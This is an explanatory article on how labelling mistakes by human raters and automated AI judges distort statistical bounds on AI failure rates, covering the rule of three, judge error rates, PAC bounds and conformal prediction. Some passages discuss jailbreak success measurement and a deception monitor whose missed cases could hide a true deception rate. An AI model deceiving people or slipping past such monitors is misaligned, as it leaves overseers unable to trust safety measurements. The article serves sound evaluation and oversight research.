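# How labelling errors affect statistical guarantees on AI failure rates

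## What a bound on a failure rate says and who decides what counts

Developers of AI systems measure a system's failure rate by running it on many inputs and counting the bad outputs. A careful report gives this rate with a margin of error or an upper limit, such as "with 95% confidence, the assistant fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases." The statistical methods behind such statements date from the 1930s and assume that someone has already sorted the outputs into failures and non-failures. People do this sorting in small tests, but a judge does most of it in large ones. A judge is an automated labeller, either a classifier trained for the job or a language model prompted to grade outputs. People and judges both make mistakes, and people also disagree about what counts as a failure.

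The failure rate is the share of outputs that count as failures under a written rule, the failure criterion, when inputs come from a stated distribution. The distribution matters as much as the rule. For example, a medical assistant's failure rate on the questions patients typed last month is a different quantity from its failure rate on attacks that a security team invented.

Testers can't check every output, so they draw a random sample, picking each input independently and with the probability that the distribution gives it. Real test suites often don't fully meet this requirement. One suite in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has 160 conversations about influence operations, ten from each of sixteen scenarios. If a model tends to fail on all ten conversations of a scenario or on none, the suite gives little more information than sixteen independent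 draws would, and a bound calculated as if there were 160 independent draws will be too tight.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

An upper confidence bound comes from a method that gives a value at or above the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%. That percentage describes the method. Any single bound is either high enough or too low, and the tester does not know which.

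Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the construction that most exact bounds still follow. For an upper bound it runs like this. Take the number of failures x in a sample of n outputs. For each candidate value p of the true rate, compute the probability of getting x failures or fewer. That probability is high when p is small, and it sinks as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

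Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain so few failures.

An exact method's coverage, the share of repetitions in which the bound holds, never falls below the stated level. Some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). However, the bound tends to be a little higher than needed to guarantee that coverage.

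With no failures at all, the sum has only one term. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, work with the short equation that remains:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The left side is the probability that n independent outputs are all clean. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Zero failures in 3,000 outputs therefore give an upper bound of 0.1%. (Without the approximation the bound is 0.0998%, and 2,995 clean outputs are enough to get under 0.1%.)

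Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use it, some of whom were claiming zero mortality after a run of operations without a death. Researchers can also use the equation to plan studies. Carter and Woolson consider a cancer drug that causes some hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and ask how many patients a pilot study of a protective treatment needs. If seven patients take the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

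One failure in 3,000 outputs raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and getting back to 0.1% takes roughly 4,740 outputs in total with no second failure. One mistaken label can therefore determine whether a system meets a 0.1% target.

The more familiar method, an estimate plus or minus a margin, breaks down when there are no failures. The estimated failure rate and its estimated margin are then both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as statistics notes from MIT show. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, give or take 0.73 points, but it gives no margin for several results of exactly 100% or 0%. An exact bound would give a small positive upper limit on the failure rate for each perfect score.

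### What the formula counts

The formula uses the sample size, the confidence level and the number of failures, counted as the outputs that the labeller flagged. Whatever the labeller's quality, the bound therefore applies to the flagged rate, the probability that this labeller flags an output from this distribution. It is also a bound on the failure rate only if the flagged rate is at least as high as the failure rate, and the labels alone cannot establish that. For example, if a judge never flagged anything, any assistant would get a bound of 0.1% after 3,000 outputs, however often it failed.

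For medical trials that report no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part, before applying the rule of three.

This distinction is easy to overlook in work on AI. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use separate symbols for the true failure rate and the judge-measured rate, and complain that most current practice treats the judge's outputs as the truth. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an ideal success criterion, which testers want to learn about but can rarely apply directly, from the judge used in its place.

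Large developers rely on automated judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes using language models to grade whether each response is unsafe under OpenAI's policy. The safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also come from automated evaluations. When Google DeepMind's staff reviewed the flagged content, they found that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". This is reassuring about the model, but it also means that the flagged rate mostly measured something other than serious failures.

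### From the harm to the label

Three translations separate the harm that worries people from the number in the column: from the harm to a written criterion, from the criterion to a reference label, and from the reference label to the judge's label. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar sequence, taken from the social sciences, that runs from a broad concept to an explicit definition, then to the instruments that apply the definition (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules), and finally to the measurements. They want arguments about the definition kept separate from arguments about the instruments. An example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows why. A tester could define undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this precise definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing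 to do with safety.

Real criteria can also miss failures they were meant to cover. Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. Someone has to choose the groups, then a definition, then the observable patterns that count, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs. Until then, outputs with slurs correctly pass under the rule, and no confidence bound reveals the omission.

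Chouldechova and colleagues looked at published tests of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and found that the studies seldom define what counts as a successful jailbreak. The researchers in one study wrote ten "harmful" prompts for each of sixteen categories in providers' usage policies. For political activities, they reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether complying with each of the ten political prompts would break OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were plainly fine.

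A criterion also has to specify the unit of counting. In another study, one attack succeeded 89% of the time and its rival 31%, but the 89% counted a success if any of 392 sampled responses to a prompt was bad, while the 31% used a single response per prompt. If a model gives a bad response to some prompt 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one bad response with a probability of 98%. Both numbers are legitimate failure rates, but they use different definitions of failure, so they can't be used to compare the attacks.

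Developers change their criteria, too. When Anthropic replaced its test suite for influence operations, it began to grade responses as harmful if they gave partial help towards a harmful outcome, even if they didn't complete the request. Such a change can raise a model's measured failure rate while its behaviour stays the same.

Next, somebody has to apply the criterion to actual outputs. The reference label is the label that testers take as correct when they check a cheaper labeller, and it usually comes from a careful human reading. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of reader, namely sociolinguists, who are trained to spot the patterns, members of the groups in question, who have experience that the linguists lack, and crowdworkers, who cost less but need more training. They also point out that abstract concepts like this one have no directly observable labels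 on which everyone agrees. Statisticians mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the reference labels are correct. For example, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat human evaluation as the ground truth and suppose that disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol resolves it. The "true" failure rate in these calculations is therefore the rate that the reference labellers would have found had they read every output, including any errors they would have made by misreading the criterion.

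The judge's label adds its own errors, which can be odd. Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples from earlier papers. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, though they rarely made that mistake with other models. Another judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker.

It is not always clear whether a questionable flag is the fault of the written criterion or of the judge applying it. Anthropic says that it deliberately grades harmful requests conservatively, and that many of the flagged responses about illegal drugs actively discouraged use but included some procedural detail. Those flags are correct if the criterion forbids such detail, but at least some of them look like false alarms if it forbids only responses that facilitate harm. Without the criterion's exact wording, nobody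 can count the judge's errors.

### The judge's two error rates

Given a criterion and reference labels, two numbers describe how a judge errs. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, is the probability that the judge flags a failure. The false positive rate (FPR), which equals one minus specificity, is the probability that it flags an output that is not a failure. To estimate them, testers need a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both reference and judge labels. The share of reference failures that the judge flags estimates the TPR, and the share of the other outputs that it flags estimates the FPR.

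If an assistant has a true failure rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs will contain, on average, 100 failures and 9,900 non-failures. A judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% would be expected to divide them as follows.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (reference label) | 80 caught | 20 missed | 100 |
| Not a failure (reference label) | 198 false alarms | 9,702 correctly passed | 9,900 |
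| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality when failures are rare. The judge in the table agrees with the reference label on 97.8% of outputs, but a judge that never flags anything would agree on 99%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend evaluating judges by Youden's J or a simple rescaling of it. Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR, so it equals 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate, in which case its flags carry no information. The judge in the table has a J of 0.78, compared with 0 for the judge that never flags.

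A J of 0.78 is high compared with the two working judges that Collot and colleagues tested on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of them safety violations. One judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, for a J of 0.61. The other caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms, for a J of 0.49.

Authors differ in which outcome they call "positive". Feng and colleagues use the word for failures, as the table does. Lee and colleagues use it for correct answers, so their specificity is the table's TPR and their sensitivity is one minus the table's FPR.

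Labelling error differs from sampling error. Another 10,000 outputs from the same assistant might by chance contain 91 failures or 108 instead of 100. The confidence bound allows for this sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The judge's error rates stay the same at any sample size. In a million outputs, the same judge would on average miss 2,000 failures and raise 19,800 false alarms, so a larger sample only makes the estimate of the flagged rate more precise. A test distribution that differs from deployment is a third problem. In the GPT-5.6 system card, for example, OpenAI reports error rates on a benchmark it built from deliberately difficult conversations, and cautions that they do not represent average production traffic.

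## How wrong labels shift a measured failure rate

Every flag is either a caught failure or a false alarm. Write θ for the system's failure rate. Caught failures then make up a share TPR × θ of all outputs and false alarms a share FPR × (1 − θ), so the flagged rate is the sum:

flagged rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

In the running example (θ = 1%, TPR = 80%, FPR = 2%), the measured failure rate is 0.80% + 1.98% = 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate, and 71% of the flags are false alarms.

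Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. In *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022) distinguish the share of people who test positive from the share who have the disease, and warn that many published studies report the share who test positive without correcting it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) similarly notes that it has become common to publish an AI judge's raw score without a correction or a confidence interval. That score is the left-hand side of the equation, and a tester who knows the TPR and FPR can solve for θ.

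The flagged rate can also be written as FPR + J × θ, where J is Youden's J. It equals the FPR for a system that never fails, and rises by J percentage points for each percentage point of real failure. Collot and colleagues prefer J as a measure of judge quality because the difference between two systems' flagged rates is their true difference multiplied by J. If the assistant's developers halve its failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls by only 14%, from 2.78% to 2.39%.

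### More labels, same error

Judge labels are cheap, but collecting more of them makes the tester more confident in a wrong failure rate. With 1,000 labels, the usual 95% margin around a measured rate of 2.78% is about 1 point either way. It shrinks to 0.3 points with 10,000 labels and to 0.03 with a million. None of these intervals contains the true rate of 1%. Three flags in 100 outputs give an exact 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes 1% because it is so wide.

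Lee and colleagues simulated this with a worse judge, one with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. For each of 21 true rates, they simulated 10,000 tests of 1,000 outputs. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values.

### False alarms make the bound too high

Subtracting θ from the flagged rate gives the judge's bias:

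bias = FPR × (1 − θ) − (1 − TPR) × θ

The first term is the share of all outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed failures. In the running example they are 1.98% and 0.20%, so the flagged rate is 1.78 percentage points too high.

An upper bound on the flagged rate is still a valid bound on the failure rate as long as false alarms are at least as numerous as missed failures, but it may be too loose to be useful. The judge with an FPR of 2% would flag 2% of a perfect system's outputs, so no amount of testing could be expected to bring the bound down to a target of 0.1%. Feng and colleagues convert such a target into the flagged rate of a system that exactly meets it. Here that rate is 2.078%, only 0.078 percentage points above the rate for a perfect system.

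Judges used in practice can be much worse than this. The two safety judges that Collot and colleagues tested flagged 19.6% and 11.6% of a set in which 8.3% of outputs were violations. If their error rates stayed the same on a system that fails 1% of the time, they would flag about 15% and 8% of its outputs. In both settings, the judge with the higher J overstates the failure rate more. J measures how well a judge preserves differences between systems, which a judge can do well even when its raw rate is far from the true rate.

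### Missed failures make the bound too low

Missed failures are more dangerous because they can push a bound below the true rate. Fortunately the equation limits the damage if the TPR is known. The false-alarm term cannot be negative, so TPR × θ cannot exceed the flagged rate. If U is a valid upper bound on the flagged rate, then

θ ≤ U / TPR

with the same confidence. This holds whatever the FPR is. The two sides of the underlying inequality are equal when there are no false alarms, which is what *How sure are you?* assumes in a study of respiratory infections in bighorn sheep. There the share of animals that test positive is simply the share infected times the test's sensitivity.

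If the judge flags none of 3,000 outputs, U is 0.1%. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.125% if the judge catches 80% of failures, and 0.5% if it catches 20%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,750 outputs without a flag in the first case and 15,000 in the second.

The calculation matters most for very low published rates. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of outputs will not violate its harassment policy, so 0.0466% will. If this is a flagged rate from a grader with a TPR of 80%, the true rate could be as high as 0.058%, before allowing for sampling error. With a TPR of 20%, it could be as high as 0.233%. A low flagged rate does limit false alarms, because FPR × (1 − θ) cannot exceed the flagged rate. A grader that flags 0.0466% of mostly harmless outputs must therefore have an FPR below about 0.05%, but its TPR could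 be anything.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI makes forecasts of this kind. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and use GPT-5 Thinking to label the results. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the forecast and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is good evidence that the simulation predicts flagged rates, but it doesn't measure how many failures the graders miss, since those failures are absent from both rates. Williams and colleagues say that the rates refer to the outputs of measurement procedures that "may be imperfect".

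### Where the two errors cancel

False alarms and missed failures pull the flagged rate in opposite directions, and at one failure rate they balance exactly. Setting the bias to zero gives

θ = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

For the judge in the running example this is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9.1%.

| True failure rate | Flagged rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | +2.0 points |
| 1% | 2.78% | +1.78 points |
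| 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 17.6% | −2.4 points |
| 40% | 33.2% | −6.8 points |

This judge's raw score is unbiased when the true failure rate is 9.1%, which is the one exception to Fiedler's statement that the raw score is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. If testers check the judge on a system with that failure rate and find that it reports the same overall rate as the human labellers, they might conclude that it needs no correction. They might then use it on a system for which it reports nearly three times the true rate.

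Above the balance point, an uncorrected test can pass a system that should fail. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a tolerance of 25%. A system that fails exactly that often would have a flagged rate of 21.5% with this judge, so a large enough uncorrected test would pass it. The balance point falls as the judge raises fewer false alarms. A judge with an FPR of 0.01% and a TPR of 80% has a balance point of 0.05%, so it understates every failure rate above that, despite raising few false alarms.

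A single set of results can overstate some rates and understate others. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulates a test for many strains of a bacterium, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.25%. The balance point, where the two kinds of error cancel out, is a prevalence of 1.2%. The test would find a strain that nobody carries in 0.25% of people, and a strain carried by 3.8% in about 3.3%. Most of the simulated strains were rare enough for the test to overstate them. A safety report with a separate flagged rate for each category of harm could have the same pattern. If testers count an output as a failure when any of 20 independent checks flags it, and each check has an FPR of 0.25%, the combined FPR is 4.9%.

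A monitor described in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows how hard it can be to tell whether false alarms and missed cases cancel out. It flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses on conversations representative of production. On a separate dataset, it caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct, so it flagged only about 4% more conversations than were deceptive. However, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common deception is. If half of the dataset was deceptive, the monitor's false positive rate was about 20%, which is too high for it to have flagged only 2.1% of production responses. Either deception was fairly rare in the dataset, at under a tenth of conversations, or the monitor's error rates were different in production. Even if the monitor also caught 84% of deception in production, the true deception rate could be anywhere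 from zero, if every flag was a false alarm, to 2.5%, if none were.

### Why high agreement with humans does not help

Developers often justify using a judge by citing r, the rate at which it agrees with human labellers. Every disagreement is either a false alarm or a missed failure, so these two groups together make up a share 1 − r of all outputs. The bias in the measured failure rate is the difference between the two groups' shares. The agreement rate therefore doesn't determine the bias, but it does limit its size to at most 1 − r.

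Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the bias can reach this limit of 1 − r in either direction, where r is the agreement rate (Proposition 2). The measured failure rate is too high by 1 − r when all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, and too low by 1 − r when they are all missed failures. The second case is possible only if the system has at least as many failures as the judge makes mistakes.

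A tester who knows only that a judge has 97.8% agreement, as in the running example, and flagged 1% of a system's outputs can conclude that the failure rate is between zero and 3.2%. The judge that never flags anything has 99% agreement when 1% of outputs fail, and it underestimates the failure rate by 1 point, the largest bias that 99% agreement allows. To guarantee a bias smaller than 0.1 points from agreement alone, a tester would need agreement above 99.9%.

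Comparisons between systems are worse off, because the judge might be too harsh on one system and too lenient on the other. Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement of r on each system guarantees the right order only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 95% agreement, that is 10 points. With 97%, a system that fails 4% of the time could have a flagged rate of 1% while one that fails 1% of the time has a flagged rate of 4%. These are worst cases, and a judge's mistakes will usually be more mixed, but the agreement rate cannot show whether they are. (In one of their constructions, a judge puts a whole set of better classifiers in exactly the reverse order.)

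*Judging the Judges* (2024) compared automated judges with human annotators on the answers of nine language models, and found that judges with over 90% agreement could still differ by more than 10 points in the scores they assigned. If those gaps are between a judge and the humans, agreement on some individual models must have been lower than the overall figure, because two raters who agree on over 90% of a set of answers can't differ by more than 10 points on that set. The gap varied with the model that wrote the answers. Gemma 2B, a small judge, scored some models higher than the humans did and others much lower.

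### Random, class-dependent and content-dependent errors

Whether a judge's TPR and FPR stay the same across systems depends on how its mistakes arise. Researchers who study learning from wrong labels distinguish several kinds of error, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) briefly defines the main three.

Random error, where every label has the same probability of being wrong whatever the output, inflates the measured failure rate when failures are rare. The mistakes would average out if failures and non-failures were equally common, but when 99% of outputs are fine, nearly all the mistakes are false alarms. A judge that gets a random 2% of labels wrong would flag 2.96% of the outputs of a system that fails 1% of the time.

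A labeller with class-dependent error, like the judge in the running example, mislabels failures with one probability and non-failures with another. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual condition that the two probabilities add up to less than one, which is the same as a positive J. One of them can be above one half, so a judge that misses 80% of failures still provides information if it wrongly flags fewer than 20% of non-failures.

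Content-dependent error also varies between outputs of the same class. A judge might catch blatant failures and miss subtle ones, or mistake one model's style for a violation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports such a pattern. Its two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 99.1% of 72,587 decisions about whether to give a failing score. Each item had seven such scores. For most of the evaluated models, the judges disagreed on at least one score in fewer than 10% of items, but the share was 30.3% for Llama 3.3 and 29.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. The answer format the test asked for may explain part of the Llama gap.

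Repeated judging reduces only some of these errors. If a judge made independent mistakes on 2% of its votes, a majority of three votes would be wrong only 0.12% of the time. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, so such a jury mostly repeats one judge's mistakes.

The names for these categories vary. Diochnos calls content-dependent error "noisy at random" and reserves "not at random" for an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt. An earlier taxonomy classifies content-dependent error as "not at random".

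For a single system on a single distribution, the flagged-rate equation and the U / TPR bound hold for all three kinds, with the TPR averaged over the system's failures and the FPR over its other outputs. The difference between the kinds appears when the outputs change. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones. If 80% of a system's failures are blatant, the TPR is 80%. If only 20% of a new version's failures are blatant, the TPR drops to 35%. With the failure rate still at 1% and the FPR at 2%, the flagged rate falls from 2.78% to 2.33%. Zero flags in 3,000 outputs would support an upper bound of 0.29% on the new version's failure rate, but a tester who still used the old TPR would report 0.125%.

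## Learning-theory and conformal guarantees computed from wrong labels

The binomial bound suits a system fixed before the test. But developers use labelled examples to build many safety components, such as when they train a filter on messages marked harmful or harmless, or adjust a cutoff until few examples labelled as failures get through. Learning theory and conformal prediction provide guarantees for these cases. Both treat the labels as correct, so a labelling error can distort both the component and its guarantee.

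### PAC bounds and flipped labels

A PAC bound (short for "probably approximately correct", a criterion that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984) limits the error of a rule learned from examples. In its usual form, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample,

true error ≤ measured error + margin

The measured error is the share of the sample on which the rule disagrees with the label. The true error is the probability that it disagrees with the label of a new input from the same distribution. The margin between them shrinks as the sample grows and widens with the number of rules the developer chose from. For N candidate rules, n examples and confidence 1 − δ, one standard margin is √(ln(N/δ) / 2n). With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 2.2 points, so a filter that disagrees with 5% of the sample's labels has a true error of at most 7.2%.

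Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the idea with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by first searching every traveller thoroughly. Suppose the official considers 1,000 rules, one of them perfect, and adopts any that fits all the examples. Then 55 searches are enough to be 98% sure that the adopted rule errs on at most 20% of travellers. The proof resembles the zero-failure calculation for a binomial bound. A rule that errs on more than 20% of travellers fits all 55 examples with a probability below 0.8^55, so the probability that any such rule among the 1,000 fits them all is under 2%.

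The calculation assumes that every search finds the truth. Angluin and Laird then let the official overlook some stashes and wrongly accuse some travellers who had contraband hidden in their luggage by someone else. In their model each label flips independently with probability η, which is below one half. Write d for the rule's error against the correct labels. The rule disagrees with a noisy label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong:

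noisy error = d × (1 − η) + (1 − d) × η = η + (1 − 2η) × d

This is the flagged-rate equation with an FPR of η and a Youden's J of 1 − 2η. If the noisy error is 5% and η is 3%, then d = 0.02 / 0.94, or about 2.1%, and more than half of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

Random flips make any rule that is right more than half the time look worse than it is, so an uncorrected PAC bound remains valid. They also leave the ranking of rules unchanged on average, because the noisy error rises steadily with d. Angluin and Laird prove that the official can still pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, given enough examples. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with no flips, that is 13% more examples when η is 3% and 25 times as many when it is 40%. The random-flip model later became common in experimental machine learning,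 as Kearns noted in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (1998).

Now suppose that 3% of the labels are systematically wrong, for example because the raters don't recognise one dialect's slurs, which appear in 3% of messages. A filter trained on these labels learns to pass the same messages. Because it agrees with the labels on them, none of these mistakes appears in the measured 5%, and the true error is 8%. At the other extreme, the filter handles all the mislabelled messages correctly. These account for 3 of the 5 points, so the true error is 2%. Without knowing how the label errors arise, a tester can say only that the true error is at most 5% + 3%, because the filter can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or the label itself is wrong. Random flips allow the exact answer of 2.1% because no filter can learn them, so the filter and the label are both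 wrong only by chance, on about 0.06% of messages.

An adversary who controls some of the examples can do more damage. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide class of problems, no learning algorithm can achieve its target error rate if the share of maliciously chosen examples is as large as that target. If the target is 0.1%, one malicious example in a thousand is enough to prevent the algorithm from achieving it.

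Safety labels are usually wrong at different rates for failures and non-failures. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed that a learner who knows both error rates can change how it counts errors and recover a guarantee about the true labels. Without such a correction, the difference in error rates can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and a labeller misses 60% of them but raises no false alarms. A perfect filter disagrees with this labeller on 0.6% of messages, while a filter that passes everything disagrees on only 0.4%. With enough data, a PAC bound would correctly certify that the filter that passes everything has the lower error against these labels.

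### How conformal methods set a threshold

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any model, however poor, by letting it return a set of answers instead of one. For an image classifier with a 90% target and 99 labelled images, the procedure is:

1. Set aside the 99 images, which the model has not trained on, as the calibration set.
2. Give each image a score that is high when its label fits the model's prediction badly, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to that label.
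3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. (In general, with n images and an allowed miss rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The set then contains the new image's label with at least 90% probability. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The 90% is an average over images and possible calibration sets, so the probability can be lower for a particular kind of image.

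Conformal risk control extends the method from missed labels to other kinds of loss. Suppose a filter gives each of an assistant's outputs a danger score and blocks those above a cutoff. A lower cutoff lets fewer failures through but blocks more harmless outputs. The developer chooses the highest cutoff at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the limit α, where n is the number of calibration outputs and k is the number of labelled failures among them that pass the filter. With 9,999 outputs and a limit of 0.1%, up to nine labelled failures may pass. Related methods compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, such as the Clopper–Pearson bound, and keep only the settings where this bound is below the limit.

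In either version, k counts labelled failures. Take the earlier labeller, which catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones, but assume it raises no false alarms. Suppose 2.5% of the assistant's outputs are failures, four fifths of them blatant. A filter that blocks the blatant failures and passes the subtle ones lets through real failures in 0.5% of all outputs. The labeller marks only a fifth of these, so the measured risk is 0.1% and the filter meets its limit. Dividing by the labeller's overall TPR of 80% would raise the estimate only to 0.125%. The correct divisor is the TPR among the failures that pass the filter, which is 20%. This gap arises when the filter and the labeller tend to miss the same failures, and measuring the labeller on unfiltered outputs will not reveal it.

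### When calibration on noisy labels is safe

Conformal prediction run on noisy labels covers the noisy labels at the promised rate of at least 1 − α. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, study when it also covers the correct labels at that rate. Their main condition is that, for any threshold, the correct label's score is at least as likely to fall below it as the noisy label's score. The noisy label's score falls below the chosen threshold with probability at least 1 − α, so under this condition the correct label's score does too.

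Random mistakes tend to satisfy this condition because a wrong label usually fits the model's prediction badly. Such labels get high scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Einbinder and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. They aimed for 90% coverage, and the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. In a similar test of conformal risk control, volunteers labelled the objects in 117 photographs and on average missed or wrongly added 1.75 labels per photograph. Calibration on these labels still kept the rate of missed objects within its limits.

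The guarantee fails for other kinds of noise. For any noise that changes the distribution of labels, some score function brings coverage below what clean labels would give. Einbinder and colleagues also found a less contrived failure when they corrupted 5% of the labels in simulated data with ten classes. Random flips raised the coverage of an ideal classifier from 90% to about 94%, but relabelling the rarest class as the most common one lowered it. Missed failures in safety data follow this second pattern, since failures are rare and a careless rater marks them as normal. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), the first version of the work, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues called corrections unnecessary except in "pathological" cases, yet they also described this noise as "not uncommon in medical applications". The final version limits the claim to noise that increases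 the variability of the labels.

If all we know about the noise is that at most a share ε of labels are wrong, the errors add as they do in a PAC bound. The set misses the noisy label with probability at most α, so it misses the correct label with probability at most α + ε. A developer could compensate by calibrating to a stricter limit, but for a limit of 0.1% this is possible only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Einbinder and colleagues give a correction of this kind but doubt that it is very useful, because the amount of noise is hard to estimate without clean labels.

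More refined corrections need more knowledge of the noise. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) adjusts prediction sets for random label contamination, mainly to remove excess caution. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) eliminates the coverage gap for data that arrive one at a time, if labels flip uniformly at a known rate. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) builds on a method that uses privileged information, meaning features available for the calibration data but not for new inputs.

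*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers a question only when the estimated risk is low enough. With clean calibration labels, it answered 84.9% of questions. After the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, it answered 8.5%, and violations of the risk limit fell from 0.11 to zero. The researchers conclude that label noise makes the method "more conservative, not less safe", but their experiment supports this only for random flips. If the wrong labels mostly marked incorrect answers as correct, the effect would be the opposite.

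### Factuality guarantees for language models

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply conformal prediction to written answers. Their method splits a GPT-4 answer into separate claims and scores each one, for instance by generating five more answers and counting how many contain the claim. It then removes claims that score below a threshold. The method sets this threshold using a set of calibration answers in which annotators have marked every claim as correct or not. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest threshold such that only correct claims remain at that threshold and at every higher one. It then uses the conformal quantile of these thresholds as the cutoff for new answers. After filtering, a new answer contains no incorrect claim with probability at least 1 − α.

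On short biographies, this raised the share of fully correct answers from roughly a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto state that the guarantee holds for any definition of correctness, whether domain experts, crowdworkers or an automated fact checker apply it. They labelled 50 answers per dataset themselves because they found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowdworkers. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect.

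If an annotator overlooks a false claim in an answer, that answer's safe threshold can fall but not rise, so the final cutoff becomes more permissive or stays the same. Marking a true claim as false can only make the cutoff stricter or leave it unchanged. Mohri and Hashimoto checked their guarantee by splitting the labelled answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and measuring on the other. This confirms that the guarantee holds relative to the labels, but it would not reveal a false claim that the annotators consistently accept, because the same labels decide correctness in both halves.

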